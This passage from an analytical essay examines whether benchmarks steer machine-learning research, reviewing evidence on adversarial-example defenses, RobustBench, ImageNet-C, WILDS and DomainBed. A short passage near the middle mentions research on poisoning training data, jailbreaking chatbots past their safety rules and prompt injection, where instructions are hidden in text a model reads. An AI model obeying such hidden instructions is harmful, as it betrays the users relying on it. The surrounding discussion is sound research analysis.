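All the examples are of ideas that survived, so at most they show that benchmarks delayed those ideas. In translation, Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks became competitive only once computing power, data and training methods had improved. Benchmarks may therefore have measured the neural systems of 1997 accurately, and the lack of suitable hardware could account for much of the delay.

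Lotfi and colleagues concede the objection that nobody can observe discoveries that were never made. They compare the situation to conservation, where biologists cannot say which lost species would have turned out to be essential, but most people still accept the case for protecting biodiversity. They also cite an analysis by Klinger and colleagues, who found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped widening and that companies' research was less varied than universities'. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this narrowing to computing costs and the organization of industry as well as to benchmarks.

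The comparison with conservation gives a reason to hedge when the cause is uncertain, but it doesn't help establish the cause. How persuasive it is depends on the drawbacks of hedging. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences should accept some papers for their novelty, regardless of their scores, and that exploratory projects should receive support for a limited time. They admit that some of that support would go to ideas that deserve to fail.

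They are most concerned about questions for which people must first agree on what success means, such as whether a system is safe or aligned with human values. An early benchmark could lead researchers to focus on the wrong definition. This concern applies less to weather shifts, where a benchmark needs no new concept because whether a foggy photograph shows a truck has a definite answer. It applies more to corner cases, because deciding how much worse it is to overlook a pedestrian than a truck requires a judgment about harm.

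Some of their own evidence counts against this. They list conference awards for safety research, interpretability teams at the leading companies and new government institutes as signs that attention to these subjects is growing. This growth occurred while benchmarks dominated the field, so benchmarks have at least not prevented it.

### How strong the causal evidence is

Much of the evidence for premise 4 is testimony. Participants can explain their motives, which publication counts cannot show. Liberman's recollection is especially useful because it describes a change in people who had resisted at first. But participants may misremember, and the people Koch and Peterson interviewed already knew that deep learning had won.

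Results on popular leaderboards provide correlational evidence. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) linked about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the papers behind them. Communities that spanned several institutions and persevered were more likely to set records, and a new record was a "watershed" for many members. This suggests people already working on a benchmark respond to one another's scores. It doesn't show whether the benchmark drew them away from another problem, and the researchers caution against generalizing beyond the benchmarks they chose.

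A before-and-after comparison would require measuring attention to each problem over time, which researchers can now do. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *RAP*, used language models to sort 356,357 papers into 269 fields and 2,187 narrower directions. Each paper counts once within a field, with its credit split equally if it belongs to several directions. A direction's share of attention is its total credit divided by the number of papers sorted into that field's directions. They then computed how each share changed from one half-year to the next.

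The sorting is imprecise. On a sample of 100 papers, one human reader matched the main model in 78% of cases and another in 63%, where a match means that they chose at least one direction in common or agreed that none applied. Giving a paper's full credit to each of its directions, instead of splitting the credit among them, changed whether a direction appeared to be growing in about 9% of the cases compared. Wu and colleagues built the data to test whether AI systems can detect and predict such trends, and did not examine their causes.

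With shares like these, someone could estimate the effect of a new benchmark by comparing its topic with similar topics that have none:

effect = (share after − share before)<sub>with benchmark</sub> − (share after − share before)<sub>without</sub>

Suppose that the share of papers on recognition in fog rises from 2% to 5% in the two years after a benchmark for it appears, while the share on comparable topics rises from 2% to 4%. Fog papers gained 3 percentage points, but subtracting the 2-point rise in comparable topics leaves only 1 that might be due to the benchmark. Even that point would be doubtful if papers on fog had already been growing faster than the others. Coakley and colleagues found that most improvements that might have been attributed to conference checklists had begun years earlier.

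A natural experiment would be more convincing, but it requires a benchmark that appeared or disappeared for reasons unrelated to interest in its subject, for example because a leaderboard's host ran out of money. DARPA's speech contests come closest, since DARPA imposed them from outside and not all researchers welcomed them. But Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that DARPA had both the authority and the resources to make shared tasks the norm. Because the contests came with funding, nobody can say what effect they would have had without it.

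Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit, which could provide another way to test whether publication draws research to a topic. If some of the randomly accepted papers introduced new kinds of tests, researchers could compare later work on those topics with later work on the topics of papers that lost the draw. Because chance would have separated the two groups, a consistent difference would be strong evidence that publication itself attracted the additional work.

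None of these studies compares attention to a robustness problem before and after a benchmark for it appeared. There is fairly good evidence that researchers adopt methods that win on prominent benchmarks. It is plausible that benchmarks also change which problems researchers study, but the evidence for this is mostly testimony and the DARPA episode. The claim that benchmarks direct attention to robustness problems in particular rests on analogy with these cases.

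### Other reasons for neglecting robustness

Commercial demand for accuracy could produce the same pattern even without benchmarks. A company that sells ads gains from a slightly better average prediction and loses little from an occasional absurd one. Koch and Peterson estimate that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, compared with just over $6 billion from the US government. If commerce is the main cause, robustness should get more attention where rare mistakes cost companies a lot of money, as in driving or medicine, even if those areas use the same kinds of benchmarks as others.

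However, the influence of commerce is hard to separate from that of benchmarks. Koch and colleagues found that companies and elite universities had created most of the widely used datasets. Benchmarks may therefore be one way commercial priorities reach academic researchers, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

Robustness may also get less attention because it is difficult. Few of the techniques that Taori and colleagues tested helped on natural shifts, and a doctoral student may reasonably avoid a subject where years of work could yield nothing. But ImageNet was also hard in 2010, and researchers kept working on it as the error rate fell year after year. Recht, quoted by Lotfi and colleagues, compares machine learning to a search process that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible". On this view, researchers accept a hard problem if they can see themselves making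 progress, so a good robustness benchmark might attract them even if the problem stayed as hard as before. If difficulty alone kept them away, a new benchmark should bring at most a brief burst of papers.

Finally, benchmarks may follow interest instead of creating it. When two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, built an early shared dataset of handwritten characters, several American laboratories were already working on character recognition and had no way to compare their results. Dehghani and colleagues give a more recent example, a grammar test that became popular after influential papers used it to compare two kinds of network. They also describe several harder variants of ImageNet as attempts to renew an aging benchmark by testing robustness, which suggests that some researchers were already interested in robustness. The DARPA contests are a counterexample, because speech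 recognition had few backers when the contests began.

The order of events can help distinguish these possibilities. If papers on a topic multiply before its benchmark appears, interest probably came first. If they multiply only afterward, the benchmark is a more likely cause, although something else, such as new funding, could have led to both the benchmark and the papers.

### The case for benchmarks

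The best-known defenders of benchmarks accept that they shape research. In his essay, Hardt lists the standard objections, including that benchmarks narrow research goals, encourage gaming and give large companies an advantage, and then concedes that "All of this is true." He argues that benchmarks have nevertheless driven the field's progress. Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put it online and competed on the same test sets for years. According to textbooks, this should have led them to methods that suited only those test sets, but the rankings held up well on new data.

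Benchmarks also let researchers try ideas with much less computation. Hardt describes how model builders often developed a design on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 and moved to ImageNet only once it looked promising. This worked because models rank in largely the same order on both datasets.

To explain why benchmarks work so well, Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that a field advances quickly when its researchers share data, share code that anyone can rerun, and compete on a common problem with a public leaderboard. A scientist can then repeat another group's experiment within minutes of hearing about it and try to improve on it. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and holds that progress is noticeably slower in fields that lack even one of the three practices. The million-dollar Netflix contest for predicting film ratings had data and a leaderboard, but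 its teams did not widely share code. Many medical researchers cannot share patient data. Other scientists share data and code but have no contest, so in Donoho's view nothing focuses a broad audience on improving a common measure.

Donoho gives these practices more credit than he gives deep learning. Before deep learning existed, contests had already brought computers to human-level performance on data such as fingerprints, faces and voices. He also believes that other designs that were easier to explain and cheaper to run could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012. If someone had entered one of them and won, it might have attracted the investment that went to neural networks.

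The comparison between fields is suggestive, but fields with open data and leaderboards may differ in other ways. Their problems may be easier to score or more interesting to companies. Donoho himself mentions the enormous sums that industry spent on deep learning.

One of the earliest shared datasets, in character recognition, exposed a method's failure to cope with unfamiliar data. As Orr and Kang recount, Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognized 78.4% of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced the method and tested it on their shared dataset of 1,800 characters written by 50 people, it recognized 19.6%. The new characters may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the original figure was wrong. But it shows that the result depended heavily on the data, which nobody could have known while each group tested its method only on its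 own.

This defense strengthens premise 4. If contests speed up research by focusing a large audience on one measure, then benchmarks influence what researchers work on. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's own Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, goes further and describes the benchmark as the only mechanism that moderates the field's scientific activity. Donoho and Hardt disagree with the critics about whether the benefits of this influence have outweighed the harms.

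They also imply a different remedy. If shared data, code and a leaderboard brought rapid progress on ordinary images, people who want more work on robustness should build the same things for robustness. This approach is promising for shifts that a fixed dataset can represent, such as changes in weather or a move to a new hospital. It is less promising for the failures that most concern Rostamzadeh and colleagues, because a leaderboard can only cover situations that somebody thought to include.

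## How research on adversarial examples grew around one measure

Adversarial examples are the hardest case for a simple version of the claim that benchmarks steer research attention. Held-out error does not reveal this weakness, and adversarial training usually increases that error. If researchers worked only on improving held-out leaderboard scores, they would have ignored the problem, but they have written thousands of papers about it. However, most researchers who proposed defenses came to judge them by a single measure, and critics argue that this measure also steered research.

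### How many papers there are

People tried to fool classifiers long before deep learning, most visibly by disguising spam. Interest grew quickly after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial images in 2013. Goodfellow (2018) attributes the timing to models' success on ordinary benchmarks. Until about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary test images that another interested few researchers. Once models began to match people on several benchmarks, an error on an image that looked unchanged was surprising. If this is right, falling test error drew attention to a robustness failure, which is the opposite of what the steering claim predicts.

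Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking defenses, kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples. A reading list by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, put the total at more than 1,000. By 2021 it was more than 3,000, according to an updated version of *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which calls the subject one of the most studied in machine learning. Carlini's list stopped in September 2025 at 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda has continued the list and had added 2,806 papers by September 1, 2026, or roughly 240 a month, bringing the total to about 16,500. Between 2021 and 2025, the rate was about 200 a month.

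The recent figures are approximate because a program trained on Carlini's list picks the papers. It includes any paper it scores at 40% or higher. Its AUC was 0.998 on held-out data, but this may overstate how well it sorts papers from 2026, because the subject has since changed. Many of the new entries concern poisoned training data or ways of getting chatbots to break their safety rules, so the total covers much more than altered images.

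Papers on adversarial examples must at first have risen as a share of all machine-learning papers, because from a tiny base in 2013 their number grew far faster than the number of papers at the conferences Coakley and colleagues studied. It is unclear whether that share has kept rising since 2021.

### The bounded-change measure

Most defense papers measure robustness in the same way. The researchers take images from an ordinary test set, such as CIFAR-10's, and set a limit ε on how far each number in an image may move. They then search for the permitted change that does the most damage and check whether the model still gives the right label. The share of images on which it does is the robust accuracy:

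robust accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ min<sub>‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε</sub> 1[ *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub> + δ) = *y*<sub>i</sub> ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because the formula takes the minimum, an image counts as wrong if even one allowed change makes the model wrong. The symbol ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> stands for the largest change to any single number. Robust accuracy is therefore 1 minus the worst-case error defined earlier, with changes limited to size ε or less.

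Suppose an image consisted of only four numbers, 120, 64, 200 and 15, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker could change each number by at most 8. The attacker could turn the image into 128, 56, 203 and 15, but could not raise the third number to 209. A real CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If each can take 17 whole values (up to eight steps up or down, or no change), the image has about 10<sup>3,780</sup> permitted versions, and the model must label all of them correctly.

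A common alternative limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker can change one value by half its range, or spread the change evenly over all 3,072 values in an image, moving each by about 2.3 steps out of 255.

The measure takes little work to use because researchers limit how much an image can change, so that its correct label should stay the same. They don't have to collect new photographs or check the altered ones. But the starting images still come from the ordinary held-out set, so the score covers only attacks on in-distribution images. It still doesn't measure how a model behaves at a new camera site or in a rare traffic situation.

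### Defenses that failed

Nobody can try 10<sup>3,780</sup> versions of an image, and computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers instead run an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error, then count the images the model mislabels. A weak attack misses harmful changes and makes the model look more robust than it is. For example, a model might mislabel 1,500 of 10,000 unaltered images, and an attack might make it mislabel 3,500 more, for a reported robust accuracy of 50%. If a better attack makes it mislabel another 2,000, the true figure is at most 30%.

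Some defenses mainly make harmful changes to an image harder to find. If a model rounds each pixel value before using it, most tiny changes have no effect on its answer, so an attacker can't tell from them which direction to try. Harmful changes still exist, and an attacker who accounts for the rounding can find them.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counted 18 defenses that later work had shown to be less robust than reported. It also described a warning sign called hardness inversion, in which a defense scores better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so such a result means that the evaluation's search for attacks was incomplete. *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2019) said that several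 hundred papers had proposed defenses and that other researchers had quickly broken most of them.

In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that they had broken all thirteen defenses they examined, which had been published at the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They had picked defenses that looked interesting, so the result doesn't show what share of all defenses would fail. But most of the teams that proposed these defenses had tried to design attacks against their own methods, as experts recommended, and had still missed the weaknesses.

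In a blog post about this work, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) blames the difficulty of testing, a shortage of expert reviewers and poor incentives. The latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received 50 to 100 papers on defenses, so some were bound to reach reviewers who could not judge them. Someone who has spent six months building a defense also has little reason to try hard to break it, because conferences seldom accept negative results. According to Carlini, reviewers rejected good papers that promised protection only against a restricted kind of attacker, so researchers had to claim high accuracy against every kind to get accepted. This is one participant's account, but it describes the pressure that premise 4 requires, applied to robust accuracy instead of ordinary accuracy.

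### The search for a real attack

Gilmer and colleagues also questioned whether the measure had much to do with security, which many of the papers gave as their motive. They found that "well over fifty" recent papers on defenses used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may alter it only within a small bound. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face such a restriction and found no compelling example.

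Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Many papers used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash, but such an attacker could also cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Neither takes any knowledge of machine learning, and wind sometimes knocks signs over too, so a car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

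The bound is also a poor measure of what people notice. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same. But where a dark pixel of value 30 lies beside a bright one of value 200, the shift changes one pixel's value by 170, more than 20 times the usual limit of 8.

The team tested the defense that then performed best on handwritten digits under the standard rules, to show how narrow its protection could be. They ignored the size limit and altered only the background, leaving the digits readable. The defended model failed on every image. A cruder attack, which required no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the digit at a random angle and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

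In the simplest attack they discuss, the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. If the model's error rate is *e*, this takes 1/*e* attempts on average. A defense that raises the error rate therefore makes the system less secure against this attack. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has an error rate of 0.5%, so the attack takes 200 attempts on average, compared with about 16 for a defended model with an error rate of 6.4%.

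Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, disagreed with this part and argued in the same paper that, for security, the overall frequency of errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them. On this view, the right trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Developers who can estimate that frequency can use both scores together, although the calculation still treats all errors as equally serious.

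### The 2019 exchange

Gilmer and another researcher took the argument further in 2019, in response to a team's explanation of adversarial examples. That team had proposed that models rely on patterns that help predict the right label but that people cannot perceive, so an attacker can alter them without anyone noticing. Gilmer and the co-author replied that these patterns were a special case of the shortcuts already familiar from distribution shift. They cited a model that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only fine detail that looks like plain gray to a person.

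They urged researchers to stop concentrating on small worst-case changes and to build harder and more varied test sets. They pointed out that adversarial training had lowered one model's accuracy on images with simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. The training made the model less sensitive to fine-grained disturbances but more sensitive to broad ones such as fog and low contrast. A model can therefore score as more robust on the standard measure and still be less robust in bad weather.

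The team fully agreed that bounded changes are a very small part of what a model should withstand. They said they used such changes because they wanted to show that models depend on patterns people cannot see, and that finding other kinds of imperceptible pattern would strengthen their case. The two sides disagreed little about the facts. The complaint about neglected failures applies much more to researchers who use the measure to claim that a system is safe than to those who use it to study how models work.

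### A standard test

Croce and colleagues launched the RobustBench leaderboard in 2020 to show which defenses worked. It fixes the dataset, the attack and the size of the permitted change, and its maintainers run the test themselves instead of relying on the numbers in a paper. Each pixel value can change by at most 8 out of 255 in the main CIFAR-10 table and 4 out of 255 for ImageNet.

The test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Three use the model's internal calculations, while the fourth uses only its outputs, which helps against defenses that obstruct the other three. None needs tuning by hand, so a researcher cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings. If an outside group finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard also lists the lower score.

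These rules seem to have made the scores much more dependable. In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table listed 98 defended models, and stronger attacks had lowered the AutoAttack score by more than one point for only four of them. One of the four is the model that Bunzel ranks as the most robust. Its score fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, which puts it second. The other models may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for. Four of the 98 defenses have a robust accuracy below 2%, including one from ICCV 2019 and one from ICLR 2020. An ordinary model with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images scores 0.0%.

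The leaderboard excludes models whose answers involve chance, models whose gradients give the attack no direction to follow, and models that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they accepted this because including every type of defense would have made the test unreliable. The choice is reasonable, but it gives researchers a reason to avoid designs that are hard to evaluate, whatever their merits.

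RobustBench's attack tables also assume an attacker who knows the model completely and stays within the bound. They exclude larger changes, shifts and rotations, and images made from scratch. Separate tables cover blur, noise and similar corruptions, and these report average accuracy over many altered images rather than accuracy under the worst alteration.

The table below shows, for each year, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 among models published by the end of that year. Each model's score is the lowest that any known attack has produced.

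| Published by the end of | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The best score rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020 and by about 8 in the following four years. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented the current leading model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They included 300 million synthetic images in its training, and they still call the problem unsolved. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the best score RobustBench listed in April 2026 was 42.66%.

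Goodfellow's way of weighing the two accuracies also shows this progress. An ordinary, undefended model might get 99.5% of unaltered images right and every attacked image wrong. The best defended model of 2018, with 87.14% accuracy on unaltered images, makes fewer errors overall than such a model only if attackers alter more than about 22% of the inputs. For the 2024 leader, with 93.68%, the threshold is about 7%. Defending a model has therefore become worthwhile in more situations, provided that attackers keep to the bound.

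Researchers may be losing interest in the leaderboard itself. In July 2026, Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 in the main CIFAR-10 table. They still use the measure, however. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defense on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with AutoAttack, along with the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014.

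### Whether the measure attracted the work

Gilmer and colleagues believe that the measure encouraged further research, and they cite the number of papers using it as evidence that "quantifiable 'rules of the game' facilitate follow-up research". By their account, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended bounded changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. The effect on research is plausible because the measure is easy to use. A student with a new defense could test it on CIFAR-10 within days and compare the result with a published number.

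The timing doesn't show whether the measure drew researchers to adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues reported the phenomenon in 2013, and Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an easy way to measure it in 2014, so there was almost no period when people knew about the problem but had no measure. Even without one, researchers could have taken up the problem because the finding was surprising, because it seemed to threaten products that companies were about to sell, or because deep learning was expanding.

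Researchers' next move, from image classifiers to language models, suggests that they don't need a clear measure to take up a problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this move in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Attackers now try to extract harmful answers from language models or, in prompt injection, hide instructions in text that the model reads. There is no agreed definition of a harmful answer and no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Researchers turned to these problems anyway, probably because so many people had begun to use the models.

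There is stronger evidence that the measure shaped how people worked. Attackers can alter an image in many ways, but nearly every defense paper in the 2018 survey allowed only one. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the most successful defenses amounted to optimizing the measure directly and did not generalize to other kinds of attack. Interest in security might explain why people studied attacks, but it does not easily explain why so many adopted a restriction that real attackers seldom face.

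It is harder to tell whether the focus on bounded changes drew effort away from likelier failures. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues considered changes that leave an image's content intact, such as cropping or a new background, largely unexplored, although security researchers had studied spam and malware for years. Taori and colleagues' comparison showed that the work on bounded changes also did little for robustness to natural shifts, such as the rebuilt ImageNet test set. But researchers who had not worked on bounded attacks might have worked on ordinary accuracy instead of failures involving fog or stop signs. None of these papers measures whether work on those failures grew more slowly as work on bounded attacks expanded, which would be needed to show displacement.

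### The case for a narrow problem

Defenders of the measure accept that real attackers aren't limited to small changes. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to such changes as "necessary but not sufficient". A model that fails against small changes will also fail against an attacker who can make both small and larger ones, because giving the attacker more options can't lower the worst-case error. The maintainers of RobustBench add that defended models have proved useful for other purposes, such as interpreting what a network has learned and adapting it to new tasks.

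A model that resists small, bounded changes can still fail on other kinds. In the digit experiment, one such model failed on every image with an altered background. Nor does a weakness to small changes necessarily deserve priority. If an attacker can already defeat a system by putting a bag over a stop sign, removing the subtler weakness may not make anyone safer until someone also addresses the simpler attack.

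The argument for studying a narrow problem is more persuasive as a strategy for science. The measure let outsiders prove that published defenses didn't work, which is much harder when the goal is vague. Rando and colleagues contrast this with research on language models, where another language model often judges whether an answer is harmful, and that judge may be wrong or open to attack. They argue that researchers who cannot solve a precisely stated problem have little hope of solving a broader one, and the slow progress on CIFAR-10 gives their argument some support.

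They also consider the objection that researchers were right to move from toy problems to real ones. They answer by separating two reasons for doing this research. A paper about security can show that an attack on a real system does harm, even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. A paper meant to advance scientific understanding should pick a well-defined problem, even an artificial one. On this view, the defense papers of the 2010s studied a reasonable problem but often justified it wrongly, since many promised security while using a measure better suited to basic research.

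## Tests built for distribution shift and corner cases, and what followed

Researchers who believe that benchmarks direct attention can build one for a failure they think others neglect. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups did this for distribution shift. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) wrote in *WILDS* that shared benchmarks can speed up research "by focusing community attention", which applies premise 4. If they are right, researchers should have taken up the new problems. Whether models then improved on the failure itself, or only on the test for it, is a separate question.

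### Artificial corruptions: ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by using software to apply 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet test images, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because a model trained on them would look more robust than it was.

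Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, the 2012 network. If *E*<sub>s,c</sub> is a model's error rate on corruption *c* at strength *s*, its corruption error is

CE<sub>c</sub> = Σ<sub>s</sub> *E*<sub>s,c</sub> / Σ<sub>s</sub> *E*<sub>s,c</sub><sup>AlexNet</sup>

and the headline figure averages this over the 15 corruptions. A second measure first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it compares how much accuracy the two models lose.

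The two measures can give very different impressions. On clean images, AlexNet has an error rate of 43.5% and the newer ResNet-50 has one of 23.9%. If fog raised these rates to 80% and 60%, the corruption error would be 60/80, or 75%, meaning that ResNet-50 made a quarter fewer errors in fog. But its error rate would have risen by 36.1 points, compared with 36.5 for AlexNet, a ratio of 99%. The real results were similar. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 scored 76.7% on the first measure and 105% on the second, so nearly all of its advantage came from being more accurate in general.

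*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes ImageNet-C as having long been the "de facto standard" for testing image models on shifted data. Within two years of its release, several groups had greatly improved their scores on it, mostly by adding altered copies of the training images (data augmentation). They generally followed the rule against training on the test corruptions.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that training images can closely resemble the test corruptions even when researchers follow the rule against training on those corruptions. Some augmentation methods overlay slightly shifted copies of a picture, which looks much like motion blur. Models trained this way did much better on motion blur without having trained on it, while models trained with altered colors did not.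 The team then created 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least similar to ImageNet-C's, as measured by a neural network's internal features. They matched the difficulty of the two sets for an ordinarily trained model. The table gives error rates on both.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
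| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds squares of noise to training images, and AugMix, which blends several simple alterations of an image, score equally well on ImageNet-C. On a new set of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, AugMix kept about 60% of its gain, while Patch Gaussian kept an eighth. ImageNet-C had therefore prompted some real progress, but one could not tell from its scores whether a method had made models more robust or had just happened to resemble the test corruptions. Models made robust by means other than augmentation, such as a different design or much more data, showed no consistent decline on the new set.

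Researchers also disagreed about whether artificial corruptions resemble real ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports that improvements on ImageNet-C accompany improvements on real blurry photographs, whereas Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to corruptions did little to predict robustness to natural shifts. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right, since gains should carry over only to real conditions that resemble the simulated ones. The choice of corruptions therefore matters. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) pointed out that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur, but no partly hidden objects and no rotated or shifted images.

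By 2025 ImageNet-C had become less useful for a different reason. Image models now learn from hundreds of millions of web pictures, many of them blurred, noisy or compressed, so Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests these models on images unlike their training data. A good score may only show that a model has trained on similar images, though it still matters to someone who needs a model to read blurry photographs. They made six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller ones or covering it with stickers. Among nine models trained on the same web collection, scores on this test had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with 10 on older tests. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers. But cameras don't produce distortions like mosaics by accident. As training collections grow, a test must become more artificial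 to remain unfamiliar, which makes it less like the conditions a model will meet in use.

### Shifts found in practice: WILDS

Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in fields such as ecology and medicine to assemble ten datasets in which the shift arose naturally rather than through artificial damage, for instance because the images came from a new hospital or the computer code from a different project. Some of the datasets test models on data from entirely new sources, while others use familiar sources and score a model by its accuracy on the group it handles worst.

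A lower score after a distribution shift may reflect harder test examples as well as the shift itself. In one dataset, a model learns to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields from some regions and is tested on fields from others. Wheat grows more densely in some places, which makes the heads harder to pick out. The researchers therefore compared two models on the same test fields, one of which had trained on some pictures from those regions. That model scored 63.3% and the other 49.6%, and the difference of 13.7 points is a better estimate of the shift's effect.

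They also tried three well-known methods for coping with shifts. CORAL makes the model's internal features statistically similar across sources, IRM looks for features that support the same classifier in every source, and Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the most errors. The table compares the best of the three with ordinary training on five of the datasets.

| Task and shift | Ordinary training, no shift | Ordinary training, shift | Best special method, shift |
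|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Tumors, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Land use, later years and worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Code completion, new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

The animal scores use a measure that combines misses and false alarms, averaged over species, and the other scores are percentages correct. A special method helped substantially only on the toxic comments, where it closed well under half of the gap.

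Koh and colleagues looked for datasets with large drops in performance and left out several real shifts that had caused little trouble, including driving scenes from different places and product reviews from different years. These gaps therefore don't show how often a change of source does harm. The selection makes sense for a benchmark meant to give people something to work on.

WILDS also addresses one of Rostamzadeh and colleagues' objections. It scores a model by its results in the worst region or at the tenth percentile of users, which keeps good results on the majority from hiding bad ones on a minority. This scoring still treats all mistakes within a group as equally serious.

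Other researchers have used the datasets heavily. Several of the studies that compared ID with OOD accuracy relied on the tissue, satellite or camera-trap images, and *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes six of the ten datasets in its collection of 29 shifted datasets. Progress on the failures is less clear. The same paper states that no training algorithm has substantially improved accuracy on shifted data, though it bases this partly on comparisons from 2020. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) likewise identifies no method that has transformed the field the way new network designs transformed image recognition. Models did get better at unfamiliar camera sites between 2018 and 2026, but broader pretraining is at least as likely an explanation as any method invented for the benchmark.

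### Ordinary training against the specialists: DomainBed

Domain generalization attracted plenty of attention before it had a common benchmark. Researchers in this area train a model on several kinds of data, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and test it on a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a hundred articles from the previous decade and collected results for more than thirty algorithms. The articles differed in their datasets, networks and tuning, so nobody could tell which algorithms worked.

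DomainBed compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, with the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts for each, which required training 45,900 networks. One of the nine was ordinary training, which pools all the data and minimizes the average error, with no special provision for new domains. Its accuracy averaged 67.0%, compared with 67.2% for the best of the eight specialized methods. Ordinary training also beat the best published result on four standard datasets. On PACS, which mixes photographs with artwork, it reached 85.7%, compared with the published 84.5%.

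Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit larger networks, more augmentation and careful tuning. Much of the progress in those hundred articles may therefore have come from differences in how the experiments were run. Their result doesn't prove that the specialized ideas are worthless because, as they acknowledge, some rival methods might also improve with the same changes.

Tuning was the hardest of these differences to pin down. A developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate without data from the new domain, and some papers didn't explain how they had done it. The choice can decide the outcome. On a set of handwritten digits with misleading artificial colors, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when data from the test domain guided the settings. When only data from the training domains guided them, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. The authors recommend treating an algorithm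 as incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

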